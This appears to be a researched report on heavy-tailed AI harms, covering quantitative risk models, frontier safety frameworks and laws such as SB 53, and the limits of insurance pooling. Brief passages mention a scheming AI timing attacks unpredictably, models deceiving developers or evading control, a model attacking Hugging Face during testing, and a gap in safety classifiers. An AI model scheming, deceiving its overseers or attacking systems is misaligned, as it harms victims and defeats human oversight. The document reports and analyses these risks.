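Suppose ε is 1%, ordinary losses have a thin tail and a mean of $1 million, and extreme losses have a scale β of $10 million. The mean extreme loss is β/(1 − ξ). At ξ = 0.5 this is $20 million, so extreme losses account for $0.2 million of the $1.19 million expected loss, or about 17%. The table gives results for other values of ξ, with ξ = 0 for comparison.

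| ξ | Mean extreme loss | Tail's share of expected loss | Chance of a loss above $100 million | Chance of a loss above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | 9% | 1 in 2.2 million | Practically zero |
| 0.5 | $20 million | 17% | 1 in 3,600 | 1 in 260,000 |
| 0.9 | $100 million | 50% | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 1 | Infinite | No finite total | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 10,000 |

Raising ξ from 0.9 to 1 increases the chance of a billion-dollar loss by only about half, but it increases the mean loss from about $2 million to infinity. It would take a long time to collect enough data to tell which value is right. A record of 10,000 losses would contain about 100 extreme ones, and even if the analyst could identify them, an estimate of ξ = 0.9 would have a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 1.3. Perrier suggests that experts choose ε and ξ at first, and for rare failures, modelers may have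 to rely on expert opinion for years.

Perrier also describes a simpler version, which gives the AI system the same distribution as the process it replaces and refits the curve as data arrive. If the fit becomes poor, the analyst can switch to a heavier tail. This version does assume smoothness until the data contradict it, which may take a while. With ε = 1%, there is a 37% chance that none of the first 100 losses is extreme.

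To illustrate the mixture, Perrier simulates a delivery business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. In one simulation, using AI at all three stages lowers the chance of a total cost above 30 units from 17% to 5%. But the average cost in the worst 5% of outcomes rises from 50 to 63 units, which a manager who tracked only how often costs passed 30 would miss.

This result illustrates the effect a heavy tail can have, but it isn't evidence that AI systems have one, because the inputs are invented. One input meant to be extreme is mild, since the rare forecasting errors average 3.7 while ordinary AI forecasting errors have a standard deviation of 10. In a second simulation, where the business moves between states such as normal operation and major failure, full use of AI does worse on every measure, including the mean. The paper's conclusion that AI typically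 lowers the mean therefore holds in only one of its two simulations.

### How the models handle harms that happen together

The models differ as much in their treatment of dependence as in their severity distributions.

| Model | Severity | Dependence | Source of numbers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Six bands, no curve | Optional analysis of interacting and spreading harms | Assessors' judgement and test evidence | None: the top band is open |
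| Murray and colleagues (SaferAI) | PERT curve for uncertainty about damage | Through benchmark scores and individual experts | Past data, nine experts, a language model | A fitted maximum for each estimate |
| Carpenter and colleagues | Exponential in the simplest case | Independent catastrophes | Scenarios that underwriters price | None in the formula, but the worst scenario in practice |
| Perrier | Ordinary losses plus a heavy tail | Gaussian copula or linked failure states | Comparable processes and expert judgement | None |

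SaferAI's models handle one kind of dependence well, the correlation between a single expert's estimates. Each simulated outcome takes all its values from the same expert, so an expert who is pessimistic about the number of attackers stays pessimistic about damage. Mixing experts within one outcome would let high and low estimates cancel out and make the total look too certain.

The models don't link one victim's loss to another's. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out that cyberattacks can cascade across connected systems and that risk models should allow for this. SaferAI's nine scenarios don't include self-spreading malware like NotPetya. For the attacks they do cover, dependence between victims wouldn't change expected yearly damage if the average damage per attack were right. But it could concentrate that damage in a few years, as in the earlier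 example of 10,000 firms that share a component.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks may come in bursts, such as after someone discovers a new weakness. But they defend the assumption that past events don't affect the timing of the next one by arguing that a scheming AI system would avoid making itself predictable. Unpredictable attacks may still not be independent, because many copies of one system could act at the same time.

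Perrier links the three stages of the delivery business with a Gaussian copula, a formula that joins separate distributions and sets how closely they move together. This copula links ordinary fluctuations much more strongly than extremes. With a correlation of 0.5, if one stage has an outcome in its worst 5%, another has a 24% chance of doing so too. For the worst 0.1%, the chance is only about 5%. Disasters can therefore rarely coincide in such a model even if every component has a heavy tail. Other copulas that Perrier mentions, such as the t copula, link extremes more closely.

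Wisakanto and colleagues ask the broadest questions about dependence. Under their method, assessors can examine how two capabilities might combine, or how a biased diagnostic system could harm patients at many hospitals that adopt similar models. Only the deeper versions of the assessment require this analysis, and its results feed into the same wide bands.

### The case for modelling without loss data

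Modellers reply to such criticism that verbal judgements also contain assumptions, but hide them. An official who calls a $100 billion catastrophe "very unlikely", for example, could mean once in 1,600 years or once in 220,000. Murray and colleagues argue in their methodology paper that a prediction that risk will rise "significantly" is hard to prove wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, its builders know to review it. Explicit formulas also let critics find the maximum in a PERT curve or replace an exponential with a power law.

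Scenario models also don't require records of past extreme losses. An engineer can estimate the chance that an attacker gets through each stage of a power company's defences even if no one has ever completed the attack. Such a model could reveal a dragon king before one appears in any loss record.

Checking predictions against real damage works much better for common harms than for rare ones. If AI added a 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion loss, there would be a 90% chance of no such loss in the next ten years. If none occurred, reviewers who relied on yearly damage figures would probably conclude that the model had exaggerated the risk.

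Murray and colleagues at SaferAI advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage. In SaferAI's methodology paper, the researchers don't claim to cover diffuse harms that build up through cascading effects, such as labour market disruption.

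## Do safety frameworks and AI laws assume that harm is smooth?

AI companies' safety frameworks and the laws that now govern those companies describe in words which harms count as extreme, which abilities call for safeguards, and when a company may release a model. Most of them concentrate on extreme events. Unlike quantitative risk models, they don't state how often harms of different sizes will occur, but several of their clauses work well only if very large harms are rare or arrive with warning.

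### What the documents cover

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own rules for its most capable models. OpenAI tracks three areas of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold, for models that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical threshold, for models that open a new route "with no ready precedent". High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models need them during development too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

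Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems in a position to sabotage important work, and one concerns AI that can automate research. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has similar thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels.

Safety frameworks began as voluntary promises. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires large developers to publish one and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act.

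| Document | Harm it targets | Only harm from one incident? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars | No |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses | For those figures |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | The most severe harms, such as existential threats; no figure | No |
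| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Severe harm; no figure | No |
| SB 53 | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Yes |
| RAISE Act | In the bill of June 2025, 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage; later amendments brought it close to SB 53 | Not in the June 2025 bill |
| EU Code of Practice | Large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society; no figure | No |

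The dollar figures differ by a factor of more than 100. None of the seven documents gives a maximum acceptable probability for the harm it targets.

### Thresholds for harm, capability and risk

A harm threshold is a size of harm, such as 50 deaths. A capability threshold is something a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A risk threshold combines size with probability, and is the only one of the three that limits the tail directly. For example, it could limit the yearly chance of an attack that kills 50 people to 1 in 10,000.

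Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, set out the arguments for using risk and capability thresholds. They recommend using compute thresholds, which depend on how much computing power went into training a model, as a first filter, because compute is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. SB 53 uses compute this way, covering only models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

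Risk thresholds are attractive mainly because they concern harm to society, which is what the public cares about. They also let a company compare cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and divide its safety budget accordingly. Setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable.

The main objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risks of AI reliably. Koessler and colleagues add that a threshold may tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates, which heavy tails make easy. If an analyst assumes a tail exponent of 1.5 instead of 0.74, the estimated chance that a billion-dollar event will pass $100 billion falls by a factor of 33, and nobody could prove the choice wrong from existing records of AI losses.

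Capability thresholds avoid much of this difficulty because developers can test what a model can do. But they are an imperfect guide to harm, which also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use these to choose capability thresholds, and then base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

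Some other industries have risk thresholds that cover the tail. Koessler and colleagues note that rules about deaths usually set a maximum frequency for each of several death tolls, which together put a ceiling on the exceedance curve. In 2001, for example, Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. SB 53 uses almost the same number of deaths but sets no maximum frequency.

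Setting probability limits for more than one level of harm matters when the tail is heavy. Suppose a regulator allows a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 for events with at least 50 deaths and 1 in 100,000 for events with at least 5,000. A technology with a tail exponent of 0.5 that only just met the first limit would pass if that were the only one, but its yearly chance of an event with at least 5,000 deaths would be 1 in 10,000, ten times the second limit.

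### What companies and regulators have adopted since 2024

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found no company with a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept, and found that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely it was to do so. In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments that year, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. The commitments allowed them to define these thresholds by capability, and companies have largely done so.

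Regulators also focus on capability. SB 53 requires developers to describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Under the EU Code, developers normally sort models into risk tiers based on capability, though they may add risk estimates. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but its published tiers describe what a model can do. DeepMind comes closer to a risk threshold, since several of its capability levels refer to the expected harm a model would add, but it gives no figure for how much added harm is unacceptable.

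Anthropic has gone furthest in publishing overall judgments of risk. Since February 2026 it has issued regular Risk Reports, which it says quantify risk across all its deployed models (Anthropic, 2026). However, it gives the results in words. In the August report, it raised its rating of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

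Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that expected harm from known misalignment is low. If most of that harm comes from events that have never happened, the claim depends on an assumption about how bad those events could be. Readers can't dispute that assumption unless Anthropic states it.

The evidence behind a risk level sometimes concerns only capability. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February 2026 report, which rated the risk from automated research as very low. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers. The model had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to support this claim. Even a perfect survey would not measure how severe the harm would be once a model could do the work.

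### Everything above $1 billion

SB 53 sets a minimum for catastrophic harm but no maximum. A loss of $1.1 billion and a loss of $1 trillion both count as catastrophic, as do 51 deaths and five million deaths. How widely losses in this category vary depends on the tail exponent, a. If losses above $1 billion follow a power law, the chance that one of them exceeds x billion dollars is x^(−a).

| | a = 0.74 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 |
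|---|---|---|---|
| Median loss | $2.6 billion | $2 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Chance of exceeding $10 billion | 18% | 10% | 3% |
| Chance of exceeding $100 billion | 3% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance of exceeding $1 trillion | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.003% |
| Share of expected loss from events above $100 billion | 83% | 55% | 9% |

The last row caps each loss at $10 trillion, since the mean would otherwise be infinite in the first two columns. The exponent of 0.74 comes from counts of victims in cyber insurance claims, so it is only a rough guide to dollar losses, and nobody knows the exponent for AI.

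The typical catastrophe causes a loss of around $2 billion in all three columns. A company that prepared for events of $1 billion to $100 billion would have covered most of the expected loss at a = 1.5, but less than one-fifth of it at a = 0.74.

OpenAI's higher bar doesn't remove the problem. A power law has the same shape at every scale, so at a = 0.74 an event that passes $100 billion has a 3% chance of passing $10 trillion, unless harm has a ceiling. The top category of any harm scale, wherever it begins, will combine very different events.

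For some purposes this doesn't matter. A duty to publish a safety framework, for example, makes sense for every developer whose model could cause a billion-dollar disaster, however much worse the disaster could get. SB 53 also lets developers use several tiers of threshold, and the legislature said it intended them to take care in proportion to the scale of foreseeable risks. Under that intent, a trillion-dollar risk calls for more care than a billion-dollar one, but each developer decides how much more.

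### The single-incident rule

SB 53 counts only harm "arising from a single incident". Suppose criminals use a model to commit 20,000 unrelated frauds of $100,000 each. The losses total $2 billion, but no single fraud comes near the threshold. If one autonomous attack took the same sum from those 20,000 victims, it would probably qualify. The law doesn't define "single incident", so courts or regulators may have to decide whether a fault that harms many customers over several months is one incident or thousands.

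A rule like this makes sense if legislators want to separate disasters from everyday harm, which other laws cover. It would be a poor basis for measuring total harm, because it leaves out damage that accumulates. OpenAI similarly tracks a capability closely only if the severe harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, which excludes harms that build up slowly and that society could still reverse.

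SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk depends on the cause of the harm as well as its size. The harm must come from a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades its developer's or user's control, or commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The definition could therefore exclude an AI-assisted attack as costly as NotPetya if a human gang directed it, or a faulty update written by an AI coding tool that accidentally disabled thousands of companies. Human-directed attacks and faulty updates are two of the main ways software has caused very large losses. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is broader here because it includes the risk that a model makes large attacks easier for people to carry out.

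The EU's approach has no single-incident rule. The AI Act defines systemic risk partly by whether harm can spread at scale, and the Code of Practice lists characteristics that make a risk more likely to be systemic. They include cascading effects, harm that moves faster than people can respond, harm that is hard to reverse, and disproportionate effects from a few actors or events. The list resembles a non-mathematical description of heavy tails, but the Code leaves it to developers to turn these characteristics into estimates.

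Incident reports under SB 53 could eventually provide data on severity, but the law isn't designed for that. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. These include any death or injury from loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer without hurting anyone, so the state should learn of some near misses. The report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, but it need not include the amount lost. From January 2027 the state will produce an anonymised yearly summary, but a total will not show how losses vary between incidents.

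### Jumps in capability

Capability thresholds assume that danger can change abruptly rather than grow gradually. But they require developers to notice when a model is approaching a threshold, which is easier to do in time if capability itself rises smoothly.

Anthropic once made this assumption openly. Its original policy called for a sixfold buffer, so that tests would give warning well before a model with six times the effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms) could reach a dangerous level. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer. It judged the risk minimal for the time being because "capability improvements happen more smoothly with scale", and added that it might need quantitative predictions later. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer from the new version of the policy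 because it considered the science of testing too immature to support one.

That statement was about capability, and harm can jump even if capability rises smoothly, as with the earlier example of a task that does damage only when someone completes all ten stages. Anthropic has also become less confident that capability rises smoothly. The August 2026 Risk Report lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

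Anthropic's threshold for automated research addresses one kind of sudden change. The company will treat it as crossed if AI capabilities advance at double the expected rate, automation plausibly explains much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling the rate is a demanding condition. In the policy's example, a year that would normally bring a ninefold increase in effective compute would have to bring an 81-fold increase. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold has been hard to define in practice. Much of the acceleration may also have happened by the time anyone has measured a doubling.

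OpenAI faced a jump in capability in 2026. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High for cybersecurity. In August, it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in its next model, Astra, and on 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI had acted on the possibility before confirming it, in line with a policy in its Frontier Governance Framework of adding a safety margin when tests are inconclusive.

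The 2025 framework defined a Critical threshold but did not yet specify safeguards for models that reached it. It required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the models it intended to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. Some work on Astra continued under stricter security, while much of the rest waited for systems that met the new standard. OpenAI also concluded that it needed a broader approach than the existing framework, which it is now rewriting, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

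A threshold can also be in the wrong place. A model that OpenAI had not designated Critical attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Axios notes that it was not Astra, the first model to receive that designation. The damage was far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so the attack doesn't prove that the threshold was too high, but it does show that a model rated below Critical can still cause a serious incident during testing.

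Astra's rating created another difficulty because the highest cyber tier in the May 2026 version of the Frontier Governance Framework has the same definition as the Critical threshold. Any more capable model would therefore fall into the same tier as Astra. The EU Code addresses this problem by requiring a developer that uses tiers to have at least one that its model has not yet reached.

### Marginal risk

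A company may argue that releasing a model adds little danger because similar models are already available. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Under its earlier policy, Anthropic promised to keep absolute risk acceptable whatever other companies did. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

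A serious argument for the change is that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that honesty about such constraints is better than promises a company won't keep, but warns that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Marginal analysis can badly understate risk when models are substitutes for one another. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models, which together create a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophic attack. If one company withdrew its model, attackers would use another, and the risk would stay at 1%. Each company's marginal risk would therefore be zero, and all five would pass a marginal test, even though the risk would disappear if they all withdrew.

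Small additions can also build up over time. If ten successive models each raise the yearly chance of an attack by a tenth, the chance ends up 2.6 times as high. A company that compared each model only with its predecessor would see ten minor changes. Near a critical point, the error could be much larger. In the model of cascading failures described earlier, a modest increase in how tightly systems depend on one another made a very large cascade about 1,700 times as likely. Someone who extrapolated from the effects of earlier small increases would have missed this.

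The documents contain some protection against gradual drift. OpenAI compares the help a model gives to novice weapon-makers with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses as its baseline a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Because these baselines stay fixed, they capture the combined effect of successive models. SB 53 is stricter in one respect, because it excludes harm from publicly available information only if that information is also available from a source other than a foundation model.

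Anthropic also limits its own use of the argument. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and relies on marginal analysis to proceed, it must publish a comparison with competitors. If the argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and the trust that oversees the company must both approve. If Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, the policy requires a delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. These conditions don't include a method for adding up the risk from several companies.

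### The case that these rules already allow for heavy tails

A defender of the frameworks can argue that they focus on extreme harm, whereas someone who thought such harm was negligible would write rules about common harms, such as fraud and bad advice. OpenAI deliberately set its definition of severe harm high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. It also acknowledges that a company may need significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred. Anthropic's policy focuses on catastrophic risks, by which it means the most severe harms that advanced AI might cause. Neither company treats the lack of a past catastrophe as proof of safety.

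The defender can add that a capability threshold doesn't need a loss distribution. If a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer must add safeguards whether the tail exponent is 0.7 or 1.5. This is valuable because so little is known about the exponent. A numerical risk threshold could do more harm than good if companies met it by picking a convenient curve. The incident records and expert estimates so far support the defender's view, since neither is enough to reliably estimate the probability of a very large AI loss.

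Judgment also lets a company act before a threshold obliges it to. Under Anthropic's policy, the company may pause development in cases its commitments don't cover. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that in November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. A rigid formula might have permitted those releases.

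This defence is convincing about which models need safeguards, but weaker about how strong the safeguards must be. OpenAI requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Anthropic recommends a strong argument that catastrophe will not become significantly more likely. Safeguards also fail. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that for eleven months it had overlooked a gap in the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. Someone has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, and the tail of the harm distribution matters for that decision.

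Suppose safeguards reduce the yearly chance of a loss above $1 billion from 10% to 0.1%. With the same $10 trillion limit as before, the remaining expected loss is about $3 million a year if a = 1.5 and about $39 million a year if a = 0.74. The AI model, its test results and its safeguards are identical in both cases. A company could reasonably accept the first figure and reject the second, but it can't determine from a capability test which one applies.

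## Can insurers pool AI losses if a few events dominate?

Insurers can pool ordinary AI losses much as they pool losses from car crashes. They can also cover heavy-tailed losses if every policy has a limit, but then policyholders, victims or the state may bear most of the expected loss. These limits do little to protect an insurer when one fault causes thousands of claims at once.

### Why pooling normally works

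An insurer collects premiums from many customers and pays the few who suffer large losses. It also needs capital for bad years, typically enough to satisfy regulators that it could survive a once-in-200-years loss. If losses are independent and each has a standard deviation of σ, the average loss across n policies has a standard deviation of σ/√n. An insurer with 10,000 policies can therefore predict its average loss ten times as precisely as one with 100, so it needs less capital per policy and can charge less.

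The table shows how much money an insurer needs per policy, from premiums and capital combined, to survive 199 years out of 200. Each policy has one independent loss a year. The exponential distribution and the power law with a = 1.5 both have a mean of $1 million, as in the opening comparison of accidents. The power law with a = 0.74 has a minimum loss of $10,000.

| Policies in the pool | Exponential | a = 1.5 | a = 0.74 | a = 0.74, no loss above $1 billion |
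|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.3 million | $11 million | $13 million | $13 million |
| 10 | $2.0 million | $6.2 million | $29 million | $29 million |
| 100 | $1.3 million | $3.5 million | $66 million | $11 million |
| 10,000 | $1.0 million | $1.5 million | $330 million | $1.3 million |

If losses are exponential, the money an insurer needs per policy falls quickly as the pool grows. If losses have a power-law tail with exponent a = 1.5, the variance is infinite, so the σ/√n rule fails, but a larger pool still needs less money per policy. At a = 0.74 with no ceiling on losses, a larger pool needs more money per policy.

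### When a larger pool is riskier

With heavy tails, the average loss across 100 policies exceeds a high level x mainly when a single loss exceeds 100x. The pool has 100 chances of such a loss, but under a power law with tail exponent a, a loss above 100x is 100^a times rarer than a loss above x. The pool's average loss is therefore about 100^(1 − a) times as likely to exceed x as the loss on one policy. This ratio is 0.1 at a = 1.5, 1 at a = 1 and 3.3 at a = 0.74.

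The rule is exact for stable distributions, a family whose sums keep the same shape as the individual losses. Ibragimov and Walden (2007), in *The limits of diversification when losses may be large*, use the fact that for such losses, with a below 1,

average of n losses has the same distribution as n^(1/a − 1) × one loss

With a = 0.74, the typical average loss per policy is about five times as high in a pool of 100 policies as for a single policy, and about 25 times as high in a pool of 10,000. This exponent is the earlier estimate for cyber events, so it is only an illustration for AI.

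*An unexpected stochastic dominance* (Chen, 2022) reports a similar result for ordinary power laws with an infinite mean. The average of several independent losses is more likely than a single loss to exceed any given amount above the minimum. Anyone who prefers smaller losses is therefore better off keeping their own risk than taking an equal share of the pool, whatever their attitude to risk.

Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024), in *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, find that firms in a market will not share their losses if each holds one infinite-mean loss, although they would share losses with a finite mean. The firms may still gain by passing losses to outsiders who have none of their own and can tolerate more risk. These outsiders might be large investors or governments.

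### How a ceiling on losses creates a trap

Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, accept that losses are finite in practice but argue that infinite-mean models often fit the data better. They add that the results of putting a ceiling on losses can depend heavily on how the analyst does it. Ibragimov and Walden show that pooling can backfire even with a ceiling, if the ceiling is high enough relative to the number of policies.

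The last column of the table shows that, with a ceiling of $1 billion, a pool of ten needs more than twice as much money per policy as a single policy does, while a pool of 10,000 needs only a tenth as much. The pool becomes safer than a single policy at about 80 policies. If the ceiling were $1 trillion, that would take well over 100,000 policies.

In *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets*, Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden (2009) use this pattern to explain why insurers may refuse to cover catastrophes even when they have enough capital between them. An insurer that takes on a few such risks becomes less safe, so each insurer stays out and the large pool that would benefit them all never forms. The trap can arise when losses are heavy-tailed and insurers have limited liability (their owners can't lose more than they invested). Ibragimov and colleagues suggest that a central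 agency could coordinate insurers.

That remedy requires enough separate risks to pool. Thousands of firms use AI to answer customers, so an agency could pool the risk of chatbot errors across many of them. But only a few companies build the most advanced models, and no agency could increase their number.

### What a policy limit leaves out

Insurers usually cap their losses by limiting what each policy pays. A $10 million limit on every policy in the table's last column would make pooling work again. An insurer with a pool of 10,000 policies would need only about $0.23 million per policy, and the limit would still cover 99.4% of losses in full.

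But with this limit, the insurer pays only about 28% of the expected loss. The other 72% comes from the 0.6% of losses that exceed the limit. Policyholders pay that part themselves, and if they go bankrupt, victims or the state bear it. A customer who looked only at how often claims exceeded the limit would think the policy covered almost everything.

Insurers already cover some heavy-tailed risks. Chen and Wang list tail exponent estimates of about 0.9 for a French insurer's marine losses and well below 1 for some large commercial property losses at Lloyd's of London. A heavy tail therefore doesn't make a risk uninsurable by itself, but it does mean that the existence of an insurance market is little guide to who would pay for a disaster.

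### One fault, many claims

A policy limit caps the size of each claim but not the number of claims. Suppose 100 companies each buy $1 billion of cover, and each has a 1% chance per year of a claim for the full amount. The expected cost is $10 million per policy. If the claims are independent, there will be four or fewer in at least 199 years out of 200, so the insurer needs about $4 billion, or $40 million per policy, to cover the claims in those years.

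Now suppose all 100 companies rely on one AI model and claim together or not at all. The expected cost is the same, but the insurer needs $100 billion, or $1 billion per policy. If investors want a 10% yearly return on that money, the cost of capital increases from about $4 million to $100 million per policy. The premium rises from roughly $14 million to $110 million, and few customers would pay that for a 1% chance of a $1 billion claim.

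Even slight dependence between losses limits how much pooling can reduce risk. If every pair of losses has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the average loss never falls below √ρ times that of a single loss. At a correlation of 0.01, the average loss on a million policies is no more predictable than the average on 100 independent ones. Kousky and Cooke (2009), in *The Unholy Trinity*, call such small links micro-correlations and list them with fat tails and tail dependence (extreme losses that tend to occur together) as a danger to insurers. Legal Planet's *insurance in a complex world* (2009) gives the example of floods, which have almost no correlation between two randomly chosen US counties but a noticeable one between large groups of counties. With a correlation of 0.01 between counties, the totals for two groups of 500 would have a correlation of 0.83.

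Sharing losses can again make matters worse when the losses are dependent and have an infinite mean. Miao, Chen and Li (2026) prove this in *Risk sharing for background risk models with infinite mean* for several kinds of losses that tend to rise together.

Insurers usually call this problem accumulation risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes their two main defences for AI: low coverage limits, and exclusions for failures at the company that supplies the underlying model. The exclusions protect insurers from an event that could ruin them, but leave customers uninsured for it. They can also be hard to enforce, because without detailed logs nobody may be able to tell whether a loss came from the supplier's model or the customer's own settings.

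Contracts also have to define what counts as one event. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* raises the same question about similar AI errors caused by one bad dataset. If they count as one event, a single limit might apply to all of them, and the customer would bear any losses above it.

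Some features of the AI market reduce accumulation. Suppliers run several models that fail in different ways, many application developers keep a backup from another supplier, and companies often repair faults quickly. These features help most when a model stops working. But if a model keeps giving plausible but wrong answers, customers may not know they need to switch.

### What insurers offered in 2026

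In September 2026 the research organisation RAND published a study by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the policy forms that US insurers had filed with state regulators. According to Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings*, they found that some insurers exclude AI losses, some explicitly cover them, and the largest group does neither. They inferred the size of that last group by elimination. Romanosky also contributed to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, so that work and the RAND study are not fully independent.

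The exclusions vary in scope. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for injury and property damage caused by generative AI. RAND has no data on how many insurers use them. The insurer Berkley filed a much broader exclusion for specialty policies. It applies even to a company's public statements about AI, so an executive sued for exaggerating what the company's AI can do would not be insured.

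A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover AI losses, depending on wording that wasn't written with AI in mind. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that such policies held more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026. These policies matter for the tail because the insurer has collected no premium for the risk and may not know how many of its customers use the same AI model. The insurer and the customer may also learn only in court whether the policy covers a loss.

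Dedicated AI cover exists but is small, with the highest limits at about $50 million. Munich Re's cover includes poor model performance, invented answers and bias, and specialist firms such as Armilla sell standalone policies. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It relies largely on what insurers say in public, so it may overstate what policies would pay. It concludes that dependence on a few models is the only new obstacle to insuring AI. It cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who argues that insurers could absorb one very large AI loss but can't readily price a supplier's mistake that hits many customers.

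The losses on record look different from that scenario. Of the 713 incidents RAND examined, 84% involved misinformation or deepfakes, and 60% of the 249 lawsuits it examined concerned intellectual property or how developers trained their models. An insurer that set prices from these records would learn about copyright and fraud, but very little about a fault in a shared model.

AI developers face the same shortage of cover. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the available insurance capacity. The prospectus also showed that insurance had not fully paid for the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The warning means that one of the largest developers doesn't expect insurance to cover the worst case, but it isn't an estimate of probability,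 because a prospectus is meant to warn investors about unlikely events.

### Is cover in the billions feasible by 2030?

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026, makes the most detailed case that insurers can do better. Its lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance services and would benefit from a larger market. The contributors, who include staff of insurers and AI developers, don't necessarily endorse every claim.

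The paper warns that the tail of AI losses seems to be getting heavier. Its evidence is weak because it rests on a handful of examples, as the discussion of incident records showed, but its account of the consequences is sound. If expected losses stay the same while the largest losses grow, insurers need more capital and must charge more. The paper adds that with a heavy enough tail, each new policy adds more catastrophe risk than its premium can cover. This holds for policies without limits when the tail exponent is below 1. For policies with limits, the main danger is accumulation, where one event leads to claims on many policies at once.

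The paper nevertheless argues that by 2030 large businesses could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by combining policies from several insurers. That would be at least 20 times today's highest limits. For this to happen, insurers would have to share data on incidents, agree on technical standards, test customers' systems repeatedly and model catastrophes together.

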